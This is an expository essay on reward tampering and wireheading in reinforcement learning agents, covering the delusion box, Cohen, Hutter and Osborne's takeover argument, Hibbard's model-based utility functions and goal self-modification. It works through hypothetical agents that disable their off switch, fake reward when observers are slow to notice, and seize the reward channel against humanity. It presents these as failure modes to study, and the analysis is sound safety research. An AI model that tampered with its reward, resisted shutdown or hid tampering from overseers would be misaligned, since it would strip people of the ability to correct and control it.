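The result depends heavily on the first condition, under which the agent loses all later reward if its code changes at all. If a replacement program kept the box's output at 1, the reward maximiser would have no reason to resist it, though the survival agent still would. The second condition lets the agent watch for threats while it fakes its reward. Ring and Orseau think, but do not prove, that real machines would behave the same way under reasonable circumstances and that a learning agent would come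 to do so in the limit.

Suppose the mail robot has a delusion box and a discount of 0.9, and an operator will switch it off after the next step unless the robot disables the switch. Without the box, the robot would have to give up a delivery attempt to disable the switch, but with it the robot can set its reward to 1 and disable the switch in the same step, because these are separate parts of one action. Disabling the switch then yields a total discounted reward of 10, compared with 1 for leaving it alone. The robot no longer needs to work for its reward, so it can spend all its ordinary actions on defending itself.

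If the robot can't disable the switch, whether it tampers with its reward depends on how closely people watch it. Suppose they leave it running as long as it delivers letters, which gives it a reward of 0.9 per step and makes its future worth 9. If it fakes its reward, they notice after k steps and switch it off for good, so tampering is worth 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ). This is more than 9 only if k is at least 22. A robot that expects to be caught sooner keeps delivering, as Hutter expected. If the reward for delivering letters were only 0.5 per step, tampering would be worthwhile with k as low as 7. A record of good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of safety, as with Bostrom's pi-calculating machine.

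Death affects the other agents differently. The goal-seeking agent might seek safety before it uses the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could achieve by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because watching for danger means receiving observations that it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to keep its code intact to learn, but it gains no utility from surviving without learning.

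### Securing the reward in the real world

A real machine would have to gain control of its inputs, and people might object. Dewey argued in 2011 that this puts a capable reward maximiser in conflict with its designers. The designers can try to arrange the world so that reward arrives only when the agent does what they want, but the agent's goal is still the reward. If it can change the arrangement so that the reward arrives whatever it does, it has every reason to.

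In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne set out the assumptions behind an argument that a reward maximiser will take over its own reward signal. Cohen and Hutter explained their main example in an article for The Decoder. Suppose a magic device displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to an agent as its reward. The device is never wrong, so the example leaves out a large practical problem. Even so, the agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward equals the number on the display, and that it equals the number the camera films.

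To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it drops the display hypothesis and starts to maximise what the camera sees. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen discusses the paper's six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
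2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, and so to understand when finding something out is worth the cost.
3. It is not likely to start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker agents in a contest that it is possible to win.

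The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the experiment, and the last two lead to catastrophe. Once the agent cares only about the camera, it wants to be sure that a 1 stays in the camera's view for as long as possible. People, asteroids or cosmic rays might interfere. More energy always gives a little more protection, so Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth and to win. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that such an agent would act even to reduce its chance of losing the maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million. For an agent whose future is worth at most 10, that gains less than 0.00001, but the agent still has a reason to pursue it, just as Bostrom's machine has a reason to keep recounting its paperclips.

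The interviewer asked why the agent would take control when it could simply alter its own memory. Cohen answered that people would then shut it down the next day, so it would still have to take control first. In the essay, he also rejects the idea of building an agent that never considers its off switch. He argues that the agent's plan would have to be robust to interruptions anyway, and might include a helper program that keeps securing the reward channel after the original machine is off.

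The essay then estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. Cohen gives optimistic probabilities to several ways of avoiding one, such as worldwide laws or the failure of one of his assumptions, and they add up to at most 61%. These probabilities are his own guesses, so the estimate is much weaker evidence of the danger than his argument is.

### Replies to the argument

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. A program that has only ever seen chess positions would need a much more complicated hypothesis to believe that it is on Earth, inside a computer that records its wins, than to believe that reward comes from winning at chess. It would therefore never test which hypothesis is true. He thinks this is little reassurance about machines that do economically useful work, because they need detailed models of computers, cameras and people anyway,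 so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

Designers might instead show the agent examples of tampering and tell it that those rewards don't count. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen considers an operator who presses a button to cancel a false reward. The agent could then hypothesise that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This also fits all the evidence and gives the agent a reason to control the button as well as the camera. Cohen acknowledges that repeated corrections might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and says he would like people to study this.

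Other designs avoid one of the remaining assumptions. An agent that maximises only its next few rewards may gain too little from the experiment to justify running it. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that does not explore in the way the second assumption requires. He has also designed an agent that works in a sealed room with its human operator, where it may be possible to show that it can't reach its reward channel during an episode. He doubts that most developers would choose such designs unless they were worried about this problem, since agents that plan far ahead and keep learning are more useful.

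The most basic objection is that an agent may understand where its reward comes from without wanting it. One reader of the essay compared such an agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what he wants. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what produces reward and then pursue that. This shows that the agent must use reward as information here, but not that it would prefer a forged score to a real one. Whether training produces agents that would is an empirical question.

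In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx treats reward as evidence of value. A person uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the light. Similarly, an agent could use reward to update its estimate of what is valuable without valuing the reward itself. A reward that the agent had manufactured would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that a person can discount once they know its cause. This would stop the agent from benefiting from the paper in front of the camera, but only if it could represent the value that the reward is evidence of. Past rewards alone can't provide that representation, because they fit the camera hypothesis just as well.

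## How a utility function over a learned model is computed

De Font Reaulx's agent would need some way to represent the value that its rewards are evidence of. In Hibbard's proposal, the designers supply this by describing what matters to them, and the agent looks for what they described in the environment model it has learned. Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. As he wrote, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his mental model of the house, which he had built from earlier observations.

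His agent works in five steps:

1. It finds the program q that best explains its history h. This program is its environment model.
2. It calculates how probable each possible sequence z of the model's hidden states is, given h.
3. It matches the designers' specification to a variable in the model.
4. It sets u(h) to the average utility of the state sequences, weighted by their probabilities.
5. It plans with u(h), using the same recursion as any other agent in this framework.

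### Choosing one program

The candidates are programs with a fixed amount of memory and a source of random numbers. Each takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations. P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h when it receives the actions in h. Hibbard's example is a program that ignores the agent's actions and emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the agent has observed 1, 0, 1, then

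P(h | q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128

A program with hidden states takes more work, because several state sequences may produce the same observations. In his book, Hibbard gives a program with two states, s0 and s1, which starts in s0. The agent takes actions a, a, b and again observes 1, 0, 1. The program can produce this history in two ways:

- It stays in s0 for two steps and then moves to s1, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024.
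- It moves to s1, returns to s0 and moves to s1 again, with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2.

P(h | q) is the sum of the two, 0.224.

A program could score a perfect 1 on this measure by reciting a stored list of everything the agent has observed, but it would be useless for prediction. Hibbard therefore multiplies by a prior that, like AIXI's, favours short programs. If |q| is the length of q in bits, the chosen model is

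λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) × 2^−|q|

By Bayes' theorem, this is the most probable program given the history. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. The two-state program makes the observations 1.75 times as probable as the simpler program does, so it would still be the less probable of the two even if it were only one bit longer. If it gained the same factor of 1.75 every three steps, it would become the more probable one after about 370 steps, even if it were 100 bits longer. The agent can therefore adopt a more complicated model as evidence for it accumulates.

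Short programs tend to predict better because a program becomes shorter when one rule covers many observations. Hibbard compares the search for short programs to the search for scientific laws. For the same reason, he prefers ordinary program code to the tables of transition probabilities often used for Markov decision processes. Such a table needs 2ⁿ states to represent a program with n bits of memory, and a rule can't be written once and reused.

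AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. These programs use no randomness, so AIXI needs many of them to represent a chance event, whereas a single program with random numbers can do this. But if an agent keeps only the best program, and that program has a probability of 51% while the only alternative has 49%, the agent plans as if the alternative were impossible. It also assigns no value to an experiment that would show which of the two is right.

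Wyeth and Hutter keep the full mixture of programs, and their theory includes Hibbard's utility functions as a special case. Everitt and Hutter (2016) write in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that Hibbard thought a mixture would also work. But each program in a mixture has its own hidden states, so the agent would have to find a match for the specification in every program.

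More data does not guarantee that the agent finds the true program. Hibbard shows that an environment may pass through early states that never recur, and unlucky observations of those states can favour a wrong program forever. He also shows that if the environment and models eventually settle into one set of states and keep revisiting them all, the best-scoring program comes to behave very much like the true one. But he assumes that the agent acts randomly, which a planning agent does not do.

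### From hidden states to utility

The agent never observes the model's hidden states, but it can infer how likely each sequence of them is. In the two-state example, the two sequences have probabilities of 0.024 and 0.2. Dividing each by their total, 0.224, gives the probabilities P(z | h, q), which are 11% and 89%. The agent is therefore 89% sure that the first action led to s1. The same calculation works for any number of sequences.

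Next, the agent must identify which part of its model the designers care about. The designers might specify "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" and supply John Smith's name, address, physical description and photographs. Some procedure must then find the variables in the model that represent him and his health. Hibbard assumes that such a procedure exists but does not describe it in detail. He notes that if it finds no match, the agent either fails or continues learning in the hope of finding one. How designers might achieve a match, and how matching can go wrong, is a large, separate problem.

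Once the agent has a match, it can calculate the utility of its history:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z), where the sum runs over the possible state sequences z

Here u(h, z) is the utility the history would have if z were the true sequence of hidden states. If utility depends on a single yes-or-no variable, the sum has only two terms.

Suppose the mail robot's model has a hidden variable for whether a letter is in the recipient's tray, and the designers specify a utility of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. A sensor then reports "delivered" 95% of the time if the letter is in the tray, and 20% of the time if it isn't.

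- The robot observes "delivered" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. The letter is then in the tray with probability 0.855/0.875, so u(h) is about 0.98.
- It observes "not delivered" with probability 0.125. The letter is then in the tray with probability 0.045/0.125, so u(h) is 0.36.

A reward maximiser that took its reward directly from the sensor would assign utilities of 1 and 0 to these histories. Hibbard's agent instead treats the sensor reading as fallible evidence about the tray.

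### Planning with the model

The planning recursion needs a probability for each possible next observation, and the chosen program supplies it:

ρ(o | ha) = P(hao | q) / P(h | q)

In the two-state example, both possible sequences end in s1, and from s1 action a always produces a 0. If the agent takes action a next, the two-state program therefore predicts a 0 with certainty, while the program without hidden states still assigns a probability of 0.8 to a 1. An agent's plans can depend heavily on which program the search selects.

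While it plans, the agent keeps q fixed and applies it to imagined future histories. For the mail robot, the expected utility of a delivery attempt is 0.875 × 0.977 + 0.125 × 0.36 = 0.9, which is simply the probability that the letter ends up in the tray. Everitt and Hutter use a shorter formula for an agent that acts only once:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s), where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s

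B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s. Weighting each state's utility by this probability also gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, without using any sensor reading. The readings matter when the robot decides what to do next. After "not delivered", a second attempt with the same chance of success raises the probability that the letter is in the tray from 0.36 to 0.94, but after "delivered" it raises it only from 0.98 to just under 1. If a second attempt takes time that the robot could spend on another letter, it is usually worth making only after "not delivered".

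### Why the calculation includes actions

Suppose the robot leaves the letter in its bag and makes the sensor read "delivered" by holding a card in front of it. The history records what the robot did, and the robot's model predicts that the card produces that reading whatever is in the tray. The probability that the letter is in the tray is therefore close to 0, and so is the utility.

Hibbard insists that utility depend on the history of actions as well as observations, because an agent whose utility function excluded actions could not take into account that some of them stop it from observing the world. The utility functions of Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser and goal-seeking agent leave actions out, so Hibbard's proposal does not contradict their results. He also points out that their argument still applies if the agent models its environment with a single random program, so a reward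 maximiser with exactly the same model as Hibbard's agent would still use the delusion box.

### Before the agent has a model

An agent needs a utility function from its first step, but the specification can't be matched to anything until the agent has learned a model. Hibbard therefore starts the agent with a training utility function, which rewards it for learning. At some step M, the agent switches to its mature utility function, which is computed from the model. Designers with experience of similar environments might choose M in advance, or the agent might switch once its model predicts well enough.

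In his book, Hibbard suggests that the training function could be the one used by Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, u(h) = −ρ(h), which gives improbable histories a higher utility than probable ones. This encourages the agent to explore, which partly makes up for its lack of incentive to test its chosen model. But until step M, the agent maximises something its designers don't ultimately care about. Hibbard acknowledges that knowledge-seeking agents are prone to unintended instrumental actions. For instance, a mail robot in training might open the letters to learn what is in them.

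In most real settings the agent should keep learning after step M, because its model will still contain errors. Hibbard suggests alternating between periods of training and normal work, perhaps according to how accurate the agent's predictions have been. Each new model may change which variable the specification matches, and therefore the utility function. The agent may have reason to resist this change.

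How much of this the agent needs depends on what its designers know about the environment:

- If they know it completely, as with chess, they can program the model themselves and define utility over its states from the start. Engineers commonly did this before Hibbard, and the new part of his proposal was to do it with a model that the agent learns.
- If they know some things about it, as with the physical world, they can't write the whole model but can describe things they expect it to contain, such as people, buildings or crop yields. Hibbard designed his method for this case.
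- If they know nothing about it, the method fails. A specification is itself an assumption about what the environment contains, so they would have no basis for writing one.

Hibbard replies that other methods do no better in the last case. A reward maximiser works as intended only if the rewards it receives from the environment accurately reflect what it should be doing, and designers who can rely on this already know something important about the environment. Designers who define a goal in terms of observations similarly need to know which observations indicate success.

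The reply is fair, but the methods require different knowledge. To use a reward, people need only recognise good results. Designers using Hibbard's method have to describe good results in advance, in terms that will match a model that does not exist yet. Everitt and Hutter accordingly rate reward maximisers as easy to control and agents with a fixed utility function over states as difficult to control, although they agree with Hibbard that the fixed-utility agents avoid self-delusion.

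### Whether a computer could find the best program

Hibbard restricts the programming language so that every program his agent considers is certain to finish, whereas AIXI has to deal with programs that might run forever. Each of Hibbard's programs uses an amount of memory fixed in advance, can't call itself, and sets the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop begins. He thinks such programs are sufficient because the universe is also finite. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can hold no more than about 10^120 bits of information.

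There are still infinitely many such programs, and in *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard wrote that no known algorithm could find the best one. He suggested limiting the search to programs below some length, at the risk of missing the best. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proved that a suitable limit always exists:

1. Take the lookup table, a program that simply recites the observations in h in order. It produces them with certainty, so P(h | q) = 1. If it is n bits long, its score is 2^−n.
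2. Any program longer than n bits has a prior below 2^−n. Its P(h | q) can't exceed 1, so its score is lower than the lookup table's.
3. The best program is therefore at most n bits long. Only finitely many programs are that short, and the agent can calculate the score of each and choose the highest.

The paper uses a prior of 4^−|q| because it allows any string of bits to be a program. There are 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ, so weights of 2^−ℓ would add up to 1 for each length, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. With weights of 4^−ℓ, the sum over all lengths is 1. In the book, Hibbard returns to 2^−|q| by requiring that no program be the beginning of another, which also keeps the sum from exceeding 1. The proof works the same way with either prior.

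The remaining steps are also computable. The model has a finite number of state sequences for any finite history, so the agent can complete the sum for u(h), provided the procedure for matching the specification always finishes. By contrast, the agent could only approximate a sum over all finite-memory programs, though to any desired accuracy.

The search is still impractical because the number of programs to check grows exponentially with the length of the history. A plain list of 400 yes-or-no observations takes at least 400 bits, and there are more than 10^120 strings of that length. That exceeds the number of bits Lloyd estimates the observable universe can hold. Real observations contain far more information. In DeepMind's Atari program, a single screen image had 7,056 pixels even after the program shrank it.

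Hibbard accepts that no agent inside a finite universe could carry out these calculations in full. A real agent would have to use an existing algorithm that learns good models but does not guarantee the best one. The proof therefore shows that the agent's definition avoids the logical obstacle that affects AIXI, but not how good a model a real machine would find or whether that model would contain the variable its designers intended.

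### Dewey's pool of utility functions

Hibbard's agent may be unsure whether a letter is in the tray, but it has no doubt that letters in trays are what counts. The agent that Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed can be unsure about that too. It keeps a pool of possible utility functions, gives each a probability that depends on its history, and maximises the weighted average:

Σ P(U | h) U(h), where the sum runs over the utility functions U in the pool

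Suppose a mail robot of this kind assigns a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that people want letters in their trays, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that they want letters handed to them. Leaving a letter in the tray has a utility of 1 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second, so its average utility is 0.7. Waiting to hand the letter over takes longer but also satisfies people who only wanted it to arrive, so it has a utility of 0.8 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second. Its average is 0.86, which is higher, so the robot waits. If later evidence raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.95, the averages become 0.95 for the tray and 0.81 for waiting, and the robot starts using the trays.

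Hibbard's robot would use whichever of the two its specification named, and evidence about people's wishes would change this only if the specification referred to those wishes. Dewey's designers don't have to choose the right utility function in advance, but they must give a rule for how evidence changes the probabilities. Everitt and Hutter conclude that how easy such an agent is to control, and whether it deludes itself, depend on this rule. With a poor rule, the agent could gain by arranging its evidence to favour a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

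Designers can also combine the two approaches, as Everitt and Hutter do. In their design, every utility function in the pool assigns values to states of the world, and the agent uses its rewards as evidence of which function is correct.

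## Why the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself

The mail robot gains nothing by holding a card in front of its sensor, because its model includes the card. Hibbard wanted to show that other agents with model-based utility functions would also avoid self-delusion. He worked through two environments in which an agent can overwrite its own observations, a simple form of the delusion box, and concluded that neither agent would overwrite them. His examples depend on a feature that most useful goals lack, but a different argument supports his conclusion for a much wider range of goals.

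### Guessing a variable the agent never observes

Hibbard's first environment has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. They change at every time step:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value instead.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

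The agent normally observes s and v. If it switches on the box, it instead observes two values it chooses. It never observes r. At each step the agent also guesses "true" or "false", and the designers specify a utility of 1 if the guess equals the variable missing from its observations, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions don't affect any of the three variables.

To use this specification, the agent first has to discover that r exists. Its observations usually repeat a cycle of seven pairs. Some pairs occur more than once in the cycle, followed by a different pair each time, so a third variable must track the position in the cycle. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway. The agent can infer from this that the box changes its observations but not the world. Hibbard also ran a short program through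 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

The agent acts before it observes, so when it guesses r at step t, the latest value of s it has seen is from step t − 1. Since r equals that value, every guess is right when the box is off. The 1% chance of a reversal makes s hard to predict, but the agent has already seen the value it needs to guess r.

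If the agent used the box at step t − 1, it must infer s from earlier observations, and it is right with probability 0.99. The longer it stays blind, the more reversals it may have missed. After 7m consecutive blind steps, its accuracy is (1 + 0.98^(4m))/2, because four of every seven possible reversals affect the value it must guess. Its accuracy is 0.96 after 7 steps, 0.72 after 70, and close to 0.5 after several hundred.

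In his book, Hibbard gives an accuracy of 0.99 with the box off and 0.5 with it on. The 0.5 is right in the long run, but his equations give 1 with the box off, and 0.99 is the accuracy after a single blind step. His conclusion still holds, since each use of the box makes the next guess less accurate and has no benefit.

### Guessing a variable the agent does observe

In the second example, the agent observes the variable s directly unless it switches on the box. The value of s stays the same for four steps and then changes to a new random value, which may equal the old one. The agent gets a utility of 1 if its guess at one step equals s at the next step.

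Hibbard calculates that the agent can predict s on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, its average falls to 0.5. But the 0.875 depends on the agent seeing the current value of s before it guesses the next one. If it acts before it observes, as his framework prescribes, the latest value it has seen is two steps older than the one it has to match. A random draw then comes between the two on half of all steps, so the average is (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75, still well above 0.5.

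Hibbard concludes that the agent will not delude itself, but his comparison shows only that it will not leave the box on permanently. An agent that knows the four-step schedule needs to see s just once after each random draw. It could use the box on the other three steps without gaining or losing utility.

### Whether the agent seeks sharper probabilities

Hibbard gives the same explanation for both results. He writes that such agents need to "sharpen the probabilities" they assign to the hidden states in order to maximise utility, so they have to keep observing the environment.

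His two agents gain nothing by deceiving themselves because they get utility from guessing correctly. If an agent gives r a probability p of being true, its best guess has an expected utility of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is 0.5 if the agent knows nothing about r and 1 if it is certain, so the designers have in effect given it an incentive to be well informed.

Most goals don't work like this. The mail robot's utility is the probability that the letter is in the tray. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0, the robot becomes certain, but its utility also falls to 0. *Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes preferences about what an agent learns from preferences about what the world does. The mail robot has only the second kind, so sharper probabilities can't be the general reason it avoids deceiving itself.

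### Why a faked observation leaves the estimate unchanged

A better explanation comes from a basic rule of probability. Let x be some fact about the world, such as that a letter is in the tray. For an agent that has taken action a and is about to receive an observation,

P(x | ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) P(x | hao), where the sum runs over the possible observations o

An agent's current probability for x equals the probability it expects to have, on average, after an observation. Yudkowsky calls this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in his essay of the same name. If the agent expects an observation to make x more probable, it should already consider x more probable. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a person checking the fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not make the person more confident that there is milk, even though seeing milk would. Self-delusion here would mean looking into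 the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

Suppose a robot looks after a plant, and its designers specify a utility of 1 if the plant is alive and 0 if it is dead. The robot currently thinks the plant is alive with probability 0.6. It could tape a photograph of a healthy plant over its camera. Its model predicts that the camera will then show a healthy plant whether the real one is alive or dead, so by Bayes' theorem the probability afterwards is

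0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

The image gives the robot no information, and its utility stays at 0.6. Hibbard describes the same effect in people. When he watches a film, he knows it is make-believe, so what he sees does not change his model of the real world.

Now suppose the robot takes an honest look instead, with a camera that is right 90% of the time:

- The camera shows a living plant with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The plant is then alive with probability 0.54/0.58 = 0.931.
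- It shows a dead plant with probability 0.42. The plant is then alive with probability 0.06/0.42 = 0.143.

The average is 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.143 = 0.6. If the robot can't act on what it learns, an honest look is worth the same as a fake one, because the robot's utility depends on the plant and neither look affects the plant.

### When looking is worth something

Observation becomes useful when the robot can act on it. Suppose the robot can replace the plant, which guarantees a living plant but lowers utility by 0.2. If the robot does not look, leaving the plant alone has an expected utility of 0.6 and replacing it has an expected utility of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot replaces it.

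If it looks first, it can choose differently in the two cases. When the camera shows a living plant, leaving it alone is worth 0.931, which is better than 0.8. When the camera shows a dead one, the robot replants. Its expected utility is now

0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.876

Looking raises the robot's expected utility by 0.076. A robot that had taped a photograph over its camera would have to decide without this information, and its expected utility would be only 0.8. By contrast, a reward maximiser that received a reward of 1 for each image of a living plant would get 1 from the photograph but could expect only 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from replanting.

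The value of looking depends on the utility penalty for replanting. If the penalty is 0.05, the robot replants whatever the camera shows, and if it is 0.9, the robot never replants, so looking is worthless in both cases. Looking has value only when the penalty is between about 0.07 and 0.86. Its value is highest, at 0.192, when the penalty is 0.4, because without looking the robot would be indifferent between its two choices.

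The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the decision for the better. Without the information, the agent has to pick one action to cover all cases, whereas with it the agent can pick the best action for each case, including the same action in every case if that is best. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931, as had Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note.

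Skyrms spells out the theorem's conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change what the agent is looking at. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also be certain that it will learn correctly from what it sees and then choose the best action. For example, a prisoner would do better not to look if a captor is about to implant a worm that reverses every conclusion the prisoner draws.

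In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow dispute a further assumption. Imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. A person can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. But if the hand is at an odd position, two of the three positions left after a glance are even, so a person who looks will bet on "even" and lose. The reverse happens if the position is even, so a person who looks always loses 60 cents, even though looking is free.

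The example works only because the person can't tell exactly what the glance revealed. Anyone who knew which three positions remained could work out that the hand was at the middle one. The example doesn't apply to Hibbard's agent, because its history records each observation exactly.

### An argument that covers every faked observation

The photograph is only one way to fake an observation, since Ring and Orseau's box can apply any program d to the true observation oᵉ. Some of these programs might hide only part of the truth, and a clever agent might find a use for one.

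The agent would still gain nothing by using the box. Without it, the agent would receive oᵉ, could calculate d(oᵉ) itself, and could then take the same ordinary actions as in its best plan that uses the box. Since the box affects only the agent's inputs, the world would develop in the same way under both plans. If utility depends only on the world and the agent's ordinary actions, both plans therefore have the same expected utility.

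Hibbard's agent has to use its estimate of the world instead of the true state, but the argument still holds. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that replacing an unseen reward with its expected value, given the agent's history, doesn't change the expected utility of any plan. This follows from the averaging rule that kept the plant's probability at 0.6.

The argument fails for a reward maximiser because an agent without the box can copy the plan's ordinary actions but not the reward, which is part of d(oᵉ). Everitt and Hutter reach the same conclusion by comparing formulas. The observed reward appears in a reward maximiser's calculation but not in that of an agent with a utility function over states. They compare the two agents to people offered a place in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them the most pleasant delusions but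 make them useless in the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent that values states of the world would not.

Hibbard did not prove anything this broad. He describes his demonstration as two examples rather than a proof that some large class of agents will not self-delude. The broader argument needs three assumptions that his examples satisfy:

- The agent's model correctly represents what the box does.
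- The specification has matched something in the world, and not something in the agent's inputs, such as the image on the camera.
- The agent judges every future by its present model. If it judges the future by a model that it will learn later, it may have a reason to influence what it learns.

### When the agent has no reason to look

By this argument, the agent gains nothing from using the box. It could still use it when observations can't improve any decision, because using the box and not using it then have equal expected utility.

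Hibbard acknowledges that this happens in a deterministic environment. Without the 1% chance of a reversal, his first agent could learn the cycle, switch the box on permanently, and still guess r correctly at every step. In his book, he replies that the real universe is fundamentally random, so an agent can never predict it perfectly. This reply is weaker than he suggests, because randomness matters only if the agent can respond to it. The plant robot that can replant for 0.05 has no use for its camera, however unpredictable the plant's health is.

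A very small benefit can break a tie. If the camera uses electricity that the robot needs for something else, the robot will switch it off. This is a milder failure than self-delusion, because the robot still replants and the plant still lives. But anyone relying on the same camera to check on the robot would lose sight of it. When observations do affect its decisions, the robot has a reason to protect the camera, which can cause other problems.

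### Tampering that the agent does not recognise

The hardest assumption to guarantee is that the model represents the box correctly. Suppose the plant robot moves a coloured filter over its lens during training and sees a healthy plant from then on. A program in which the filter makes dead plants look green fits these observations, but so does one in which moving the filter revives plants. If the second program is shorter, or is the only one the search finds, the robot adopts it. Without intending to deceive itself, the robot then moves the filter whenever a plant looks sick, and expects a utility near 1 while the plants die.

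Hibbard's first agent avoided this mistake because it could switch the box off and find the cycle where it should have been. If the filter gets stuck, the robot may never see anything that distinguishes the two programs, just as past rewards alone can't rule out Cohen's camera hypothesis.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines Hibbard's proposal under the name "belief-based rewards" and reaches a similar verdict. In its test case, an agent should collect diamonds on a grid but sees only four nearby tiles. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. A reward maximiser fills its view with fake diamonds and goes to the goal area, where it collects reward for each one. A reward based on the agent's beliefs can prevent this because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later by trying to add a fifth fake diamond,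 which removes them all. To predict what it will see after that, the agent has to keep track of where the real diamonds are.

The proposal therefore works only if observations sometimes reveal how the task is going and the reward function correctly identifies what the agent believes. If the function wrongly classifies some state of the agent's model as a belief that the task has succeeded, the agent may be able to raise its reward by entering that state.

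If no observation ever bears on what the designers value, the agent can't learn about it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* compares this to a person who values a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effect, rather than people in Africa, whose well-being someone can measure. The agent can learn about Hibbard's hidden variable r because, although it never observes r itself, it sees the same value in s one step earlier and in v one step later.

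In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his agents need accurate models, but argues that inaccurate ones cause much simpler failures than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He is right that any agent with a bad model is dangerous, but a maximiser is especially likely to act on some kinds of error, because it compares many possible actions and takes the one its model rates highest. If the model underrates the watering can, the robot may leave it unused, but if it overrates the filter, the robot will choose the filter again and again, and each healthy-looking image will seem to confirm that it works.

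## Whether the agent will rewrite its goal or steer what it learns

A mail robot that gains nothing by faking its sensor readings might still have an easy way to get a high score if it can edit its own program. It could replace its utility function with one that gives every history a value of 1. A utility function designed to prevent self-delusion would then achieve little, because the agent could remove it. Hibbard raised this possibility in *Model-based Utility Functions* and proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent will not change its utility function.

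### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard's self-modifying agent makes two choices at each step. It chooses an action, and it chooses the policy that will make both choices at the next step. The value of a policy π is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha), where a and π′ are the action and next policy that π chooses

v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao), where the sum runs over the possible observations o

The same utility function u appears at every step, even if the next policy π′ pursues something else. The agent, π*, picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Proposition 4 states that π* always picks itself as the next policy, provided that:

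- the discount γ is constant
- nothing in the environment can read or rewrite the agent's program
- the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain

In his book, Hibbard adds that the agent must have enough computing power to carry out the calculation.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy were worth more than keeping π*. The value of an action is an average over the observations that may follow it, so the other policy would have to be worth more than π* after at least one of them. The present utility is the same for both policies at that point, so the difference would have to come from their next choices. But π* by definition makes the best choice available, so the other policy can't do better.

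The proof doesn't depend on how the agent computes its utility, so it also applies to a reward maximiser, which would keep its goal of maximising reward and still use the delusion box. The proof is also compatible with an agent improving its environment model. According to Hibbard, an agent can't use its present model to judge whether a different one would predict better. It has to learn the better model from its history, so he treats this learning as part of the agent's definition rather than as one of its choices.

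### Three agents that can edit themselves

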